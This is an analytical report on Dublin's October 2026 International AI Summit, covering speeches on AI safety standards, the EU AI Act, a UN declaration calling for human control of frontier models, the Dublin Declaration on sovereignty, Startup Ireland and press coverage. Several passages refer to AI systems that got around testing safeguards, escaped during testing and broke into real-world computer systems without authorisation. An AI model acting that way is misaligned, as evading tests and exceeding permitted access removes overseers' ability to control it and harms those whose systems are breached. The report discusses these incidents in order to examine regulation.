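Almost anyone could agree to that, including people who disagree about every specific rule. The harder questions are whether a regulator may block the release of a model, who checks a company's own tests and how large the fines should be. Smith also spoke about safety without mentioning the data protection rules that Ireland was renegotiating in the Digital Omnibus, and a technology company can consistently ask for stricter safety law and looser privacy law.

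Large companies may also have a commercial reason to accept certification. Microsoft or Google can pay for a long series of tests more easily than a start-up can. Hassabis's proposal would partly address this, because a small company with a weak model would face lighter checks, but it would not help a small company trying to build a strong model.

Before he reached Dublin, Smith had already told the BBC that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or a washing machine. He wanted global rules, with Britain taking the lead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. On the day of the summit, AFP reported his call for "real and effective" standards like those in other industries, and Deccan Chronicle used the phrase in its headline, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

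The comparison with milk fits Britain better than the EU. Under the AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. So Smith was asking the world for some things EU law already required. The July break-ins happened anyway, which suggests that either the duties are too weak or nobody had enforced them.

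The Commission had only gained its enforcement powers over these companies in August. Virkkunen said it had now written to all the major AI companies to ask what safety and security measures they had in place. 刘 reported more specifically that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes and break-ins during testing. Both accounts could be true if the Commission asked every company general questions and asked those two about their own cases. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a serious breach, though a request for information does not mean it will do so.

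McGrath said the EU was ahead of others on AI regulation but could not do the work alone, because AI crosses borders. The two executives agreed with him on the need for cooperation, but the three differed on who should lead it. Smith suggested Britain, Hassabis a new international body, and McGrath the EU, with partners joining what it had begun. The White House had chosen a voluntary accord with American companies, so it was unlikely to follow any of them soon.

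Carolan recorded that Mairead McGuinness asked the panel of European corporate leaders, from Siemens, Zalando, Ericsson and others, what kind of regulation Europe should pursue, but did not record their answers. Those answers could have given the view of companies that mostly build AI into other products and services.

The companies' earlier positions give some idea of what they wanted. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, had called in July 2025 for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules. Ericsson's chief executive had signed an open letter in 2024 against inconsistent European regulation. Zalando had sued to avoid the stricter duties the EU places on very large online platforms, and lost in 2025. All three had objected to rules that already applied to them or soon would, while Smith and Hassabis were mostly asking for new rules.

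### The September declaration

Three weeks before the summit, at the UN General Assembly in New York, Martin had endorsed a joint declaration called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. "Frontier" models are the most capable at any given time. The declaration is a non-binding statement by individual leaders, although NewsIreland.EU printed the full text under the label "UN resolution".

The first list of signatories had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of the countries were EU members, among them Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya were also on the list. France, Britain, the United States and China were not. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Other leaders could sign later.

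The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, almost certainly referring to the July cases. They added: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They made separate requests of companies, governments and UN members. The table compares these requests with what speakers said in Dublin or to journalists around the summit.

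| Request in the declaration | Closest remark around the summit |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Hassabis: test new models offline first. Virkkunen: companies do too little testing |
| Independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks | Hassabis: certification, though he did not say who would carry it out |
| Common standards across governments | Smith: standards like those in other industries |
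| Shared reporting of serious incidents | Smith: incident reports |
| An international institution that can set standards and help verify them | Hassabis: an international standards body |
| A meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold | None reported |

The overlap is considerable and came mostly from company executives. No speaker mentioned the declaration itself in the remarks that The News International and 刘 reported. The Irish Times led its account of Martin's speech with jobs in the public service. Martin did act on the subject at home, however. The day before, The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported that he was about to chair a new cabinet committee on the regulation and impact of AI.

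The declaration was vague on the most important point, which is who would make testing mandatory. Its signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing legally mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so. The summit brought together Martin, two commissioners and most of the large American developers, so it was a good opportunity to ask the companies whether they would accept outside evaluators before each release. Smith and Hassabis sounded willing in principle, but neither committed to this in their reported remarks.

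The Dublin remarks understandably left out the threshold. Governments would first have to agree on a measurement, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network, and then on what to do when a model passes the threshold. That could mean delaying a product, which is a much greater sacrifice for a company than supporting standards in general.

### Dependence on American suppliers

Virkkunen is responsible for "tech sovereignty", and her answer to Europe's dependence was to build more computing power in Europe. AI factories give European researchers an alternative to renting computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They do less to reduce dependence on American chipmakers, because most of the EU's newest supercomputers run on chips from Nvidia and AMD.

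The next major speaker was Brad Smith of Microsoft, one of the companies that Europe depends on. He had tried to calm European fears in Brussels in April 2025 by promising that Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise has some credibility because Microsoft has sued the American government before, but customers who rely on it still depend on Microsoft to keep its word and on American judges to rule in its favour.

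If the Commission found an American model unsafe and had it withdrawn, European hospitals and companies that used it would need a replacement. There are few good European models, so they would probably switch to another American one. Virkkunen's two aims, control over AI and less dependence on foreign suppliers, therefore support each other better in the long run than in the next few years.

### Work

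Smith also said that AI's effect on the labour market might take 25 years to play out, according to The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026). Factories similarly took decades to make good use of electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around the new motors.

A change that is slow overall can still be sudden for some people. The content moderators at Covalen in Dublin were already facing redundancy. The Irish estimate that AI could displace almost 200,000 jobs was for the short to medium term, rather than the middle of the century. It is compatible with Smith's figure, but a government that planned only for the slower change would help many of these workers too late.

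Martin made a firmer promise about a smaller group, saying that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service. Public employees were on strike over pay that day. The state can keep such a promise more easily than a private company because it is the employer. How much the promise covers depends on what he meant by displacement. A department that gives retiring clerical staff's work to software displaces no current employee, but it has fewer jobs for new applicants.

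He gave no similar assurance to employees of private companies, and could hardly have done so. He offered them the new forum on AI's effects in the workplace. The unions wanted something stronger, a right to negotiate before an employer brings in an AI system.

The Communications Workers' Union had a chance to argue for this in its short session with Technology Ireland, but Carolan's report does not include what the union's representative said. Martin had left after Virkkunen finished speaking, so he did not hear the representative in the hall unless he came back later.

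## The Dublin Declaration and the other announcements

The workplace forum was one of several announcements that the Irish government made around the summit. Carolan also named the Dublin Declaration, a start-up incubator and a cabinet subcommittee on AI. The government had set up the start-up body, Startup Ireland, the day before, when Micheál Martin also took the plan for the subcommittee to Cabinet. Of these launches, only the Declaration and a course for ten AI start-ups belonged to the summit itself.

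Carolan did not mention the strategy to speed up the use of AI in selected sectors, which officials had intended to launch at the summit. Her list was only a selection, so the omission doesn't prove that the strategy was late. But it would have been the announcement closest to the summit's theme, so she would probably have included it if it had been launched.

### What the signatories pledged

The document's full title is the "Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence". It contains six points of agreement, according to *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (Kitson, 2026), an episode of the Irish site TechCentral's technology podcast. Kitson expected people to remember the summit only for the Declaration.

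The declaration's section on sovereignty drew the most specific criticism. Marie Boran quoted two of the section's pledges in her column *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (2026), which TechCentral published two days after the summit. The signatories promised to "reduce critical dependencies" and to support organisations in Europe in keeping "effective control" of their data, "knowledge assets" and "AI-enabled capabilities".

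A dependency is critical, in the ordinary sense, if an organisation could not replace the supplier quickly and could not do its work in the meantime. A hospital has such a dependency, for example, if it keeps all its patient records in one company's cloud. It could reduce the risk by keeping a second copy elsewhere, or by signing a contract that lets it move its records at short notice. It could also hire a second cloud company, but if both companies are American, it would depend less on either of them and just as much on the United States. Whether that would fulfil the pledge depends on what the signatories meant by sovereignty, and Boran found no definition in the text.

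The second pledge covers more than data. "Knowledge assets" presumably include the manuals, designs and other know-how that a company feeds into an AI system. "AI-enabled capabilities" are the things it can do only with AI. A factory might own every photograph of its products and still be unable to inspect the products because its supplier has withdrawn the inspection model. To keep control of that capability, the factory would need a model it can run on its own computers or a replacement it has already tested.

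Neither of the quoted pledges contains a number, a date or a sum of money, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken them. A government could have promised, for instance, to publish within a year a list of the foreign suppliers that its hospitals and tax office could not do without.

### Who signed, and what the signatures are worth

Niamh Smyth signed for Ireland. Boran noticed that Italy and Spain were missing from the signature pages, and that the document gave no reason.

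Italy and Spain, the EU's third and fourth most populous countries, have almost a quarter of its people between them. Their missing signatures leave a sizeable gap in a document that Carolan quotes as a "shared vision" for AI "across Europe". They didn't necessarily refuse to sign, since a minister may be absent or may need approval from colleagues at home. Spain had joined the declaration on frontier models in September, so it was not avoiding all joint statements on AI. It was opposing the Irish presidency's clause on AI training in the Digital Omnibus that month, but nothing connects that dispute with the Declaration.

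The Declaration is almost certainly a political promise, so a government that ignored it might be embarrassed but would not end up in court. The signatures did not make it EU law. Governments can also bind themselves to one another by treaty, but "shared vision" is not treaty language. The Irish constitution requires the government to lay international agreements before the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, and to get its approval for any that cost public money.

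There were many such promises that autumn. Martin had endorsed one in New York three weeks earlier, and on 10 November the Dutch government published another, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). These promises can still be useful, because an official negotiating a law on cloud computing or public purchasing can remind another government of what its minister signed. Such reminders work better when the commitment is precise.

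Smyth is a junior minister, and much of what the pledges would require in Ireland is outside her responsibilities. The energy minister handles the electricity supply to data centres, and the minister for public spending oversees the civil service. Smyth's signature committed Ireland politically, but she would need those ministers to do most of the work.

### What was new since Berlin

Smyth signed the Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Much of the Dublin Declaration's section on sovereignty takes the same position, and the Berlin text is clearer on some points.

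In Berlin the ministers defined sovereignty as Europe's ability to make its own digital decisions. Those decisions should rest on evidence and "concrete risk assessment", according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, and the ministers ruled out isolation and protectionism. The Dublin Declaration does not repeat all this, perhaps because it seemed unnecessary, but a reader who has only that text would not know it.

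The ministers in Berlin were also more open about one source of the problem. Digital Watch's *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* says they wanted to protect Europe's most sensitive data from undue outside interference and from the laws of non-European countries. Boran complained that the Dublin Declaration never says whom Europe depends on, by which she meant the United States.

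The Berlin text also named some practical tools. These included the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving who you are, and the Once-Only Technical System, which lets public authorities in different countries exchange a citizen's documents so that the citizen doesn't have to resubmit them. These were existing EU projects, so the ministers were mostly endorsing work already under way. They also called for long-term investment in a list of technologies that included supercomputers, semiconductors and satellites, with AI listed last. They acknowledged that public money was limited.

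The Dublin summit was entirely about AI. The signatories included sovereignty among their aims, alongside trust and safety, although sovereignty can conflict with the other two when the safest model is American.

The pledge on "AI-enabled capabilities" also looks like an addition. The Berlin passage on sensitive data is about who can read the data, while the Dublin pledge also covers whether an organisation can keep working if it loses access to a model. European data protection law does little about that risk, because a supplier can switch off a service without looking at anybody's data.

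### The criticism from TechCentral

Boran's headline continues "but we can't afford to go it alone", but she gave no estimate of what independence would cost. She mainly accused Ireland of promising to reduce a dependence that it earns money from.

Her figures came from a report that the consultancy KPMG wrote for the Department in March 2026. KPMG counted 72 working data centre buildings in Ireland, with 1,543 megawatts of installed computing capacity. About 88% of that capacity was in "hyperscale" (very large) facilities on nine sites, an average of roughly 150 megawatts per site. KPMG named Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and Microsoft, all American companies, as examples of operators.

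KPMG counted another 300 megawatts of grid connections under contract up to 2030, and 1.4 gigawatts at earlier stages. Boran added that AWS had won permission at the start of the year for three more data centres at Cruiserath in north Dublin.

KPMG wrote that its study "excludes consideration of national security and digital sovereignty risks". The exclusion covered the risks of foreign ownership or control of data centres. Consultants often limit a study in this way, and the government may have examined these risks elsewhere, so the exclusion does not show that the government ignored them. But the department that commissioned the KPMG report also organised the summit. In October its minister of state signed a pledge on sovereignty, a subject left out of the data centre study that the department had accepted in March.

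A study that included sovereignty would have to identify which Irish public services run on those nine sites and how long each would take to move. It would also have to separate Irish dependence from European dependence, because companies serve customers across Europe from data centres in Dublin.

Boran's most useful point is about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The law followed a dispute with Microsoft, which had refused to comply with a warrant for a customer's emails because they were on a server in Dublin. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the Act. An American company's data centre in Ireland therefore gives Europe jobs and perhaps faster connections, but does not put the data beyond the reach of American law.

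Under the law, investigators need a warrant or another legal order, and a company can challenge some of these in court. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data on the orders of foreign courts, so a company that obeys one law may break the other. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with a key that the cloud company does not have. This helps less with AI, because a model normally has to work on readable text or images. An organisation using an American company's model on secret documents usually has to let that company's computers read them, at least briefly.

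Boran's complaint about supercomputers is weaker. The EU has placed its AI factories in Finland, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and other countries, and chose Ireland only for an "antenna" that complements the factories' services. Boran compared this to a satellite dish aimed at someone else's sovereignty. But if the aim is European rather than Irish independence, a country of about five and a half million people can reasonably share a supercomputer with its neighbours.

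She was fair to the companies, which employ people and pay tax in Ireland. Waste heat from an AWS data centre also warms a campus of the Technological University Dublin. She called Ireland's decision to attract the companies a rational bet that had paid off very well so far. But she objected to doing both at once, and her best example was Smyth, who signed the Declaration and then introduced Brad Smith of Microsoft as the keynote speaker.

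Smyth had partly answered this in Berlin, when she spoke of pursuing sovereignty openly and of "trusted partners". On that view, Europe can keep buying from Microsoft as long as it could manage without Microsoft in an emergency. This position is consistent and fits the word "critical" in the Dublin pledge, but it only works if somebody decides which dependencies are critical. Ireland has a financial reason to keep that list short, because it taxes profits that would fall if European customers left American cloud companies.

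The suspicion came up again in late November, when witnesses from the music industry told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad regarded Ireland as "light touch" on AI regulation because it relied on technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). James Geoghegan, a TD from the governing party Fine Gael, called one spokesman's remarks "fairly charged", but the committee was to question the Department about them. The witnesses were describing Ireland's reputation rather than a particular decision, and their industry had its own dispute with AI companies over the use of recordings to train models.

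### Startup Ireland

Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish-owned companies, runs Startup Ireland. The government formally established Startup Ireland on Tuesday 13 October and published a roadmap the same day, according to IrishCentral's *Enterprise Ireland launches Startup Ireland to create 1,000 new businesses* (2026). The initiative is meant to bring together government departments, agencies, investors, universities and companies so that founders can find money, advice and foreign customers more easily. The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, called it a "landmark initiative".

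Startup Ireland's first projects are a National Startup Hub in Dublin and an AI accelerator, a short, intensive programme in which young companies get advice and introductions to investors. The initiative as a whole aims for 1,000 new start-ups by 2030. Coverage sometimes attached figures to the wrong part of the initiative. For example, Kitson (2026), in *Enterprise Ireland announces new start-up accelerator at AI Summit*, gave the 1,000 start-ups as a goal of the accelerator, which has room for ten companies.

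| Layer | Size | When the public heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Startup Ireland, the overall initiative | 1,000 new start-ups by 2030, 35% of those supported led by women, and 20% more start-ups reaching €1 million in turnover | Formally established 13 October |
| National Accelerator Programme, which pays for accelerators | €21 million over three years | Earlier in 2026 |
| AI Accelerator, the programme's first specialist course | Ten companies for 12 weeks | Launched at the summit, 14 October |

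Enterprise Ireland had already announced the €21 million at its annual Start-up Day, as its *Over €32 million invested in Irish Startups in 2025* (2026) shows. A sponsored article from May, The Irish Times' *National accelerator programme launched to support start-ups* (2026), gives the three-year period and describes the programme as the successor to the National Digital Research Centre, an older state-funded accelerator. The budget is €7 million a year for all the accelerators together.

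The start-ups are also due to receive investment. Two days before the summit, *Government plans to back 1,000 new start-ups with investments up to €100,000* (Hosford, 2026) described the AI accelerator as separate from this investment plan. If all 1,000 companies received the maximum, the cost would be €100 million, nearly five times the accelerator budget, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

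The headline target is less ambitious than it sounds. Enterprise Ireland had already set itself the goal of supporting 1,000 new start-ups from 2025 to 2029, or 200 a year. In 2025 it supported 198, investing €32.9 million. It could nearly reach the old target by continuing at that rate, and the new target allows about the same amount of time. Of the start-ups it supported in 2025, 52% already had AI at the centre of their product or service.

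The turnover goal is a better test than the number of start-ups supported, which an agency can raise by accepting more applicants. A company needs customers to reach €1 million in turnover.

Enterprise Ireland was much bolder in an internal briefing. The Currency's *Startup Ireland hopes to back 1,000 new start-ups in five years* quotes its chief executive, Jenny Melia, predicting that the initiative would support 10,000 entrepreneurs and deliver "a projected €15 return for every €1 invested". That figure means little without a definition of "return". It would be quite plausible if it meant company sales over several years, but extraordinary if it meant extra tax. The prediction also came from the agency that wanted to run the programme.

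### The AI accelerator and its partners

Dogpatch Labs, a start-up centre in Dublin, runs the AI accelerator. The accelerator takes no shares in the companies, according to ThinkBusiness' *AI accelerator to scale up Irish start-ups*, while many private accelerators ask for several per cent. Participants get weekly one-to-one sessions and a two-day trip to Paris to meet investors and customers. Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland, the agency for foreign investment, will also introduce them to multinationals, which may be the most valuable benefit for a firm that needs its first large customer.

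More than 30 partners are involved. ThinkBusiness names twelve technology companies among them. Eight also had speakers at the summit: Analog Devices, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stripe. Eligible start-ups can get more than €1 million in "potential" credits for cloud computing and other technology. If that is the total for all ten start-ups, it comes to about €100,000 each.

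Credits save a young company money when it has little, but they also help cloud companies win customers. A start-up that builds its product on free Google or Amazon services has to start paying when the credits run out, and by then switching may be slow and expensive. Ireland launched the programme on the same day it signed a pledge to reduce critical dependencies, yet the programme could create new dependencies for ten of the country's most promising AI companies.

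That doesn't make the accelerator a mistake. Ten start-ups will not change Europe's position, and they would be at a disadvantage if they had to avoid the best tools while their competitors used them. The organisers could reduce the problem cheaply by teaching the founders to build products that can switch between models and clouds. They could also look for more European partners.

The accelerator could not have shown any results by early December. Even if the ten companies had started on launch day, their 12 weeks would not have ended until January 2027.

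### The cabinet committee on AI

The Irish Times described Martin's new body as a committee on the regulation and impact of AI, while Carolan called it a subcommittee. The government does not appear to have published a list of its other members or a date for its first meeting.

In Ireland, a cabinet committee is a group of ministers who work through a subject before the full government decides. One could be useful for AI because responsibility for it is spread across departments. Burke's department wants more investment in data centres, for example, while the energy minister has to find the electricity and keep within climate law. Smyth can't settle such a disagreement as a junior minister, but the Taoiseach can.

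The committee was also the obvious body to turn the Dublin Declaration into instructions for departments. Its ministers could decide which of the state's suppliers are critical and order a plan for replacing each one. Sovereignty is not in the remit The Irish Times described, although the word "impact" is broad enough to include it.

A possible first sign of activity by the new committee came a month later. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reported that officials had prepared a paper on AI in public service reform for ministers to discuss at a cabinet committee on Monday 16 November. The officials argued that the technology should improve services and shorten waiting times for citizens. The committee may have been the new one, but it could equally have been another that deals with public services.

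The paper was about how the state can use AI, only one part of the committee's subject. It is also relevant to Martin's promise at the summit that AI would not bring "displacement" in the public service. Rethinking how government operates normally means changing what public employees do, and some of the reduction in waiting times would probably come from software doing work that clerks do now.

Outsiders may find it difficult to follow the committee's work because Irish freedom of information law lets the government withhold many records of cabinet committees. They will mostly learn what it has done when ministers publish a bill or announce a decision. Progress on the Declaration may also be hard to track because its pledges on sovereignty have no deadlines. As of early December, the signatories do not appear to have announced a list of critical dependencies or a date for reviewing their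 progress.

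## How the press judged the summit

News reports on the summit mostly led with what the speakers said about AI, and few judged the event itself. The harshest critic was Liz Carolan, who published three articles about the summit between 9 and 18 October. The most favourable assessment was an Irish Times opinion piece of 19 October on how Ireland could profit from AI.

### Carolan's criticism

Carolan wrote two of the articles for Tech Policy Press, an American nonprofit outlet. In the first, five days before the summit, Carolan questioned whose interests Ireland was representing. The country was about to host a closed event at which business had 82% of the speaking slots, while chairing talks on the Digital Omnibus, which would change the rules for many of the same companies.

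She reported that critics thought the government pandered to technology companies because it was afraid of losing them. That week the government had announced a budget with income tax cuts, higher welfare payments and help with energy bills, and she wrote that corporation tax from these companies had made it possible. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council warned that such giveaways deepened the country's dependence on "high-risk corporation tax". Some also feared that Ireland would become less attractive to American firms as valuable tax schemes run out by 2030.

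Her second article, a dispatch from the RDS on the evening of 14 October, was lighter in tone. Carolan described dimmed lights, smoke machines and an early-morning dance routine in the style of *Riverdance*, none of which seemed to stir an audience in "muted suits and sensible footwear". Several people there told her they thought the summit was mostly a national branding exercise. She concluded that the government would probably be happy, because the summit had succeeded in making Ireland look innovative.

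There is little evidence for the branding verdict. Carolan did not name the attendees or say how many there were or whom they worked for. She wrote that they "surmised" the government's motive, so they were guessing too. An Irish official would be a much better source for this claim than a visitor who had come for one panel.

Carolan also had a position before she arrived. She founded Digital Action, a global campaign organisation, and Tech Policy Press describes her as an advocate with a particular interest in corporate accountability. In May, her *Why is Ireland's Government cheerleading for privately owned AI?* criticised a new state training programme, which she thought would do nothing to persuade people that the state was shaping how AI changes the country. This background is a reason for caution about her opinions, but less so about her facts. Readers can check her count of speakers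 against the agenda, and the €341,000 cost she gives for the summit comes from the parliamentary record.

Her third article, *Who was the Government AI conference actually for?*, appeared in the Irish Examiner on 18 October. Carolan (2026) called Ireland's strategy of attracting foreign investment "a pair of golden handcuffs", because the country could lose tax revenue and jobs if it displeased American companies. She saw the result in the government's "deference to Big Tech" at the summit.

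### The favourable case

The next day, The Irish Times' *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (2026) treated the same dependence as an advantage. It ran as opinion in the business section and described the role of IDA Ireland, the state agency for foreign investment. The agency's job is to work with the 1,800 multinationals already in the country "to expand their mandates" and to attract the next wave of AI investment. A mandate here is the work that a parent company gives its Irish office, so an office that began with customer support might later take on engineering.

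This is essentially the case made by IDA Ireland, which had helped to plan the summit. It is no more neutral than Carolan's, but it has some evidence behind it. In March, for example, Anthropic announced that it would create 200 jobs in Ireland in engineering, operations, sales and compliance. That is a small number in a sector that employs more than 100,000 people. The announcement also came seven months before the summit, so it is better evidence for the investment strategy than for holding a conference.

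Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the government a similar endorsement. He said Ireland was "well-positioned for future of AI", according to the headline of *Microsoft president Brad Smith*, an Irish Times business podcast. Investors may take this seriously, since Microsoft has invested heavily in Ireland. But praise was to be expected, because Smith was speaking to an Irish interviewer in the week he was a guest of the Irish government.

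Carolan and IDA Ireland's supporters agree more than their headlines suggest, because both think a few foreign companies matter enormously to Ireland. They disagree about what Ireland gives up in return, which Carolan thinks includes the government's freedom to regulate. The Irish Times headline, which refers to a dividend "while mitigating the risks", implies that a country can attract these companies and still regulate them strictly. Ireland's handling of the Omnibus is one test of whether it can do both.

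### What the news reports led with

The Irish Times covered the summit from more angles than any other outlet here. It ran at least four news reports, and in an editorial headlined "who controls the machines?" The Irish Times (2026) called the questions raised by faster AI progress "real, serious and potentially existential". Elsewhere the emphasis varied widely:

| Outlet | Date | Led with | Tone towards the summit |
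|---|---|---|---|
| Hot Press (Casey) | 8 October | The planned protest | Neutral |
| Irish Examiner (Hosford) | 9 October | The assurance that strikes would not affect the summit | Neutral |
| Anglo Celt | 13 October | The importance of the event | Favourable |
| The Irish Times, business news | 14 October | Warnings about AI | Neutral |
| The Irish Times, technology news | 14 October | Jobs in the public service | Neutral |
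| AFP, in several newspapers | 14 October | Warnings about AI and calls for safety standards | Neutral |
| TechCentral | 16 October | The Dublin Declaration | Critical |
| Irish Examiner (Carolan) | 18 October | Deference to technology companies | Critical |
| The Irish Times, opinion | 19 October | Investment | Favourable |
| NPR | 19 October | Workers' concerns at the counter-summit | Mainly about the rival event |

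RTÉ, the national broadcaster, had covered both sides earlier in the year. It reported in March that the government hoped to attract investment, and in July that the unions were demanding an invitation.

Some of the Irish coverage repeated official publicity. The Anglo-Celt's preview and its report the next day described the summit's importance in almost the same words, which suggests that the wording came from a press release. The report quotes only Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI. The newspaper is based in Cavan, in Smyth's constituency, so it had good reason to report what she said, but the article does not mention that anyone objected.

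The Irish Examiner was also too generous before the event. Hosford wrote that "EU heads of state" would attend, but no foreign head of state or government was on the agenda.

On 14 October, the strike over public-sector pay was a bigger story in Ireland than the AI summit, and an Associated Press report on the strike reached American readers.

### Coverage outside Ireland

Reports from the summit appeared in English, Spanish and Chinese. The foreign press covered it because Smith and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had talked about AI agents breaking into computers, a subject that mattered everywhere. Newspapers in India or Pakistan had much less reason to report on the speaker dispute or the accelerator for Irish start-ups.

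Press interest was narrower than the number of foreign outlets suggests. Newspapers abroad reprinted stories from the news agency AFP, so one reporter's work could appear in many countries. NPR did its own reporting in Dublin, but on the workers' event rather than the government's.

The summit does not seem to have made a lasting impression on everyone who follows European technology. A month later, the technology outlet The Next Web published *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which was about a different meeting. Calling that meeting the first is defensible, because the October event was a conference hosted by one government and the EU's leaders did not gather there. Still, the Department had spent months presenting its event as Europe's flagship AI summit of the autumn, and The Next Web apparently did not consider it one.

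### Access for journalists

Carolan saw "a select handful of journalists" inside the RDS. The organisers do not appear to have published how many reporters they admitted or turned away, or how they chose.

The organisers admitted at least one critical reporter, Carolan, who had published an article criticising the summit five days earlier. AFP quoted remarks that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission made to journalists as she arrived, and the picture agency EPA had a photographer there. Reporters elsewhere could hear the speeches on the live stream, so the limits on access probably did little harm to coverage of what Hassabis or Smith said.

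The limits on press attendance particularly hurt reporting on the industry's access to government. Video of the stage does not show which executives are talking to which officials, and a reporter watching at home cannot question them. The guest list was also secret, so only the few journalists in the building could find out who was meeting whom, and they had one day to do it in a crowd of perhaps 1,500.

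### Was it a branding exercise?

The government itself had more or less presented the summit as a showcase for Ireland. In March, RTÉ reported that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment had described Ireland as "the location of choice for leading global tech companies and AI providers". Smyth wanted to show "what Irish leadership looks like on the world stage", according to pulseit.news, a digital health site that carried the announcement. In a June statement from the department, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, called the summit an opportunity to "showcase the strength and diversity of Ireland's AI ecosystem".

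These statements are better evidence than Carolan's unnamed attendees, and they make the criticism less damaging. Governments promote their countries all the time, and €341,000 plus the agencies' unknown share is not much for a state that earns billions from foreign companies. The fair complaint is that Ireland used its EU Council presidency to promote itself, even though some other member states compete with it for investment.

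Calling the summit "mostly" a branding event is also too strong. Hassabis and Smith made specific proposals about testing and emergency controls, and governments signed a declaration, though a vague one. The best-known guests also talked about AI systems that had got out of control, which would be unlikely at a pure branding event.

The branding probably also worked less well than Carolan supposed. Foreign newspapers mentioned Dublin mainly as the place where Hassabis gave his warning, so their readers would have learned little about Irish innovation. The government may have cared more about the executives in the hall, who decide where to put offices and data centres. Their opinion of Ireland would show in later investments, but two weeks is too short a time for those to appear.

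### Industry access during the Omnibus talks

A speaker list shows whom a government wanted to hear from in public, but not that any speaker changed a law. Showing that would require evidence that a company had a request and a chance to make it, and that the text later changed in a way that matched the request and that other governments had not already wanted.

The summit gave technology companies a chance to lobby officials. Carolan saw Irish and EU officials mingling with technology executives, and one speaker, Robin Colwell, was Intel's head of government affairs, a job that normally includes lobbying. But Carolan did not report any private meeting about the Omnibus at the summit, or any request that a company made there. The most specific reported example of companies' access to officials was Burke's earlier dinner with Meta executives.

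The dates are also evidence that the summit did not produce the most disputed clause. The Irish draft with that clause, on AI training, had leaked more than three weeks earlier, and some large member states already backed the clause. If companies influenced it, they did so before they came to Dublin. The large ones have lobbyists in Brussels all year and did not need a conference to lobby governments.

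The summit could still have affected the final wording. The ambassadors agreed on a common text on 21 October, a week after the speeches, so comparing it with the Irish draft of 2 October would show what changed in between. All three of Carolan's articles appeared before that common text existed.

Official registers may provide more evidence. Anyone who lobbies Irish ministers or senior officials on legislation generally has to declare it, and the returns for September to December are due in January 2027. European commissioners must publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks, but the rule does not cover spontaneous encounters, such as a conversation between panel sessions.

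NewsIreland.EU reported that Martin endorsed the September declaration on frontier models. This is weak evidence that the government does not simply defer to these companies, since some of them might not welcome mandatory testing. But the declaration did not cover the use of personal data, the main issue in the Omnibus, so a government could take a firm position on dangerous models in New York and still accommodate the companies on data in Brussels.

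Carolan's argument is strongest on unequal access, where it doesn't require proof that anybody changed the law. Companies got a day with ministers and commissioners, while privacy campaigners, who had at least as much to say about the Omnibus, got no speaking slot. Even if no one mentioned the bill, officials heard a lot about what companies hoped to do with AI and much less about the people whose data they might use.

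Opening the event to the public might not have fixed this. India's AI summit in February was the first in its series that people could attend without an invitation, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, welcomed that but noted that civil society groups had no part in the main discussions on the day the big technology companies' chief executives attended. The Dublin organisers could have kept their invitation system and given two or three of the 45 slots to independent experts.

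### The government's reply

Martin's new workplace forum partly met the unions' complaint, but he did not address the argument about the Omnibus in his reported remarks. Carolan's dispatch also includes no government response to the branding criticism.

Smyth's speech came closer to defending the summit. According to the Anglo Celt, she said that AI needed "an ecosystem that brings together talent, technology, research and enterprise", and that a commitment to responsible AI would let people enjoy its benefits without "needing to worry" about harm. By that description, researchers belonged in the discussion, but the agenda had no academics. Her remarks on responsible AI also fell well short of the discussion of fundamental rights and equality that IHREC had asked her department to put on the programme.

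## European AI Innovation Month, 14 October to 17 November

The conference at the RDS was the first of three "flagship" summits in European AI Innovation Month. The second, on AI in scientific research, opened in Dublin the next day. The third, the Apply AI Summit, closed the series in Brussels on 17 November. Smaller events took place in the weeks between.

### How the month worked

Henna Virkkunen announced the month at the AI Impact Summit in India. According to the European Commission's *European AI Innovation Month*, the Commission led the initiative in partnership with the Irish presidency. Its purpose was to show how people develop and use AI in different parts of the European economy.

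In its first notice, published under the same title, the European Commission promised "a coherent narrative" on politics, research and industrial use. The three summits roughly match those subjects. The Irish government's conference presented the political vision, the science summit covered research, and the Brussels event covered industry. The notice also gave the length as four weeks, but the month lasted exactly five.

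Two of the three flagship summits took place in the first three days of the Innovation Month and the third on the last day, leaving a month in between for smaller events. The table lists the flagship summits and some other events from the same weeks.

| Date | Event | Place | Organiser | Connection with the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | International AI Summit | Dublin | The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, with the Commission | Flagship summit |
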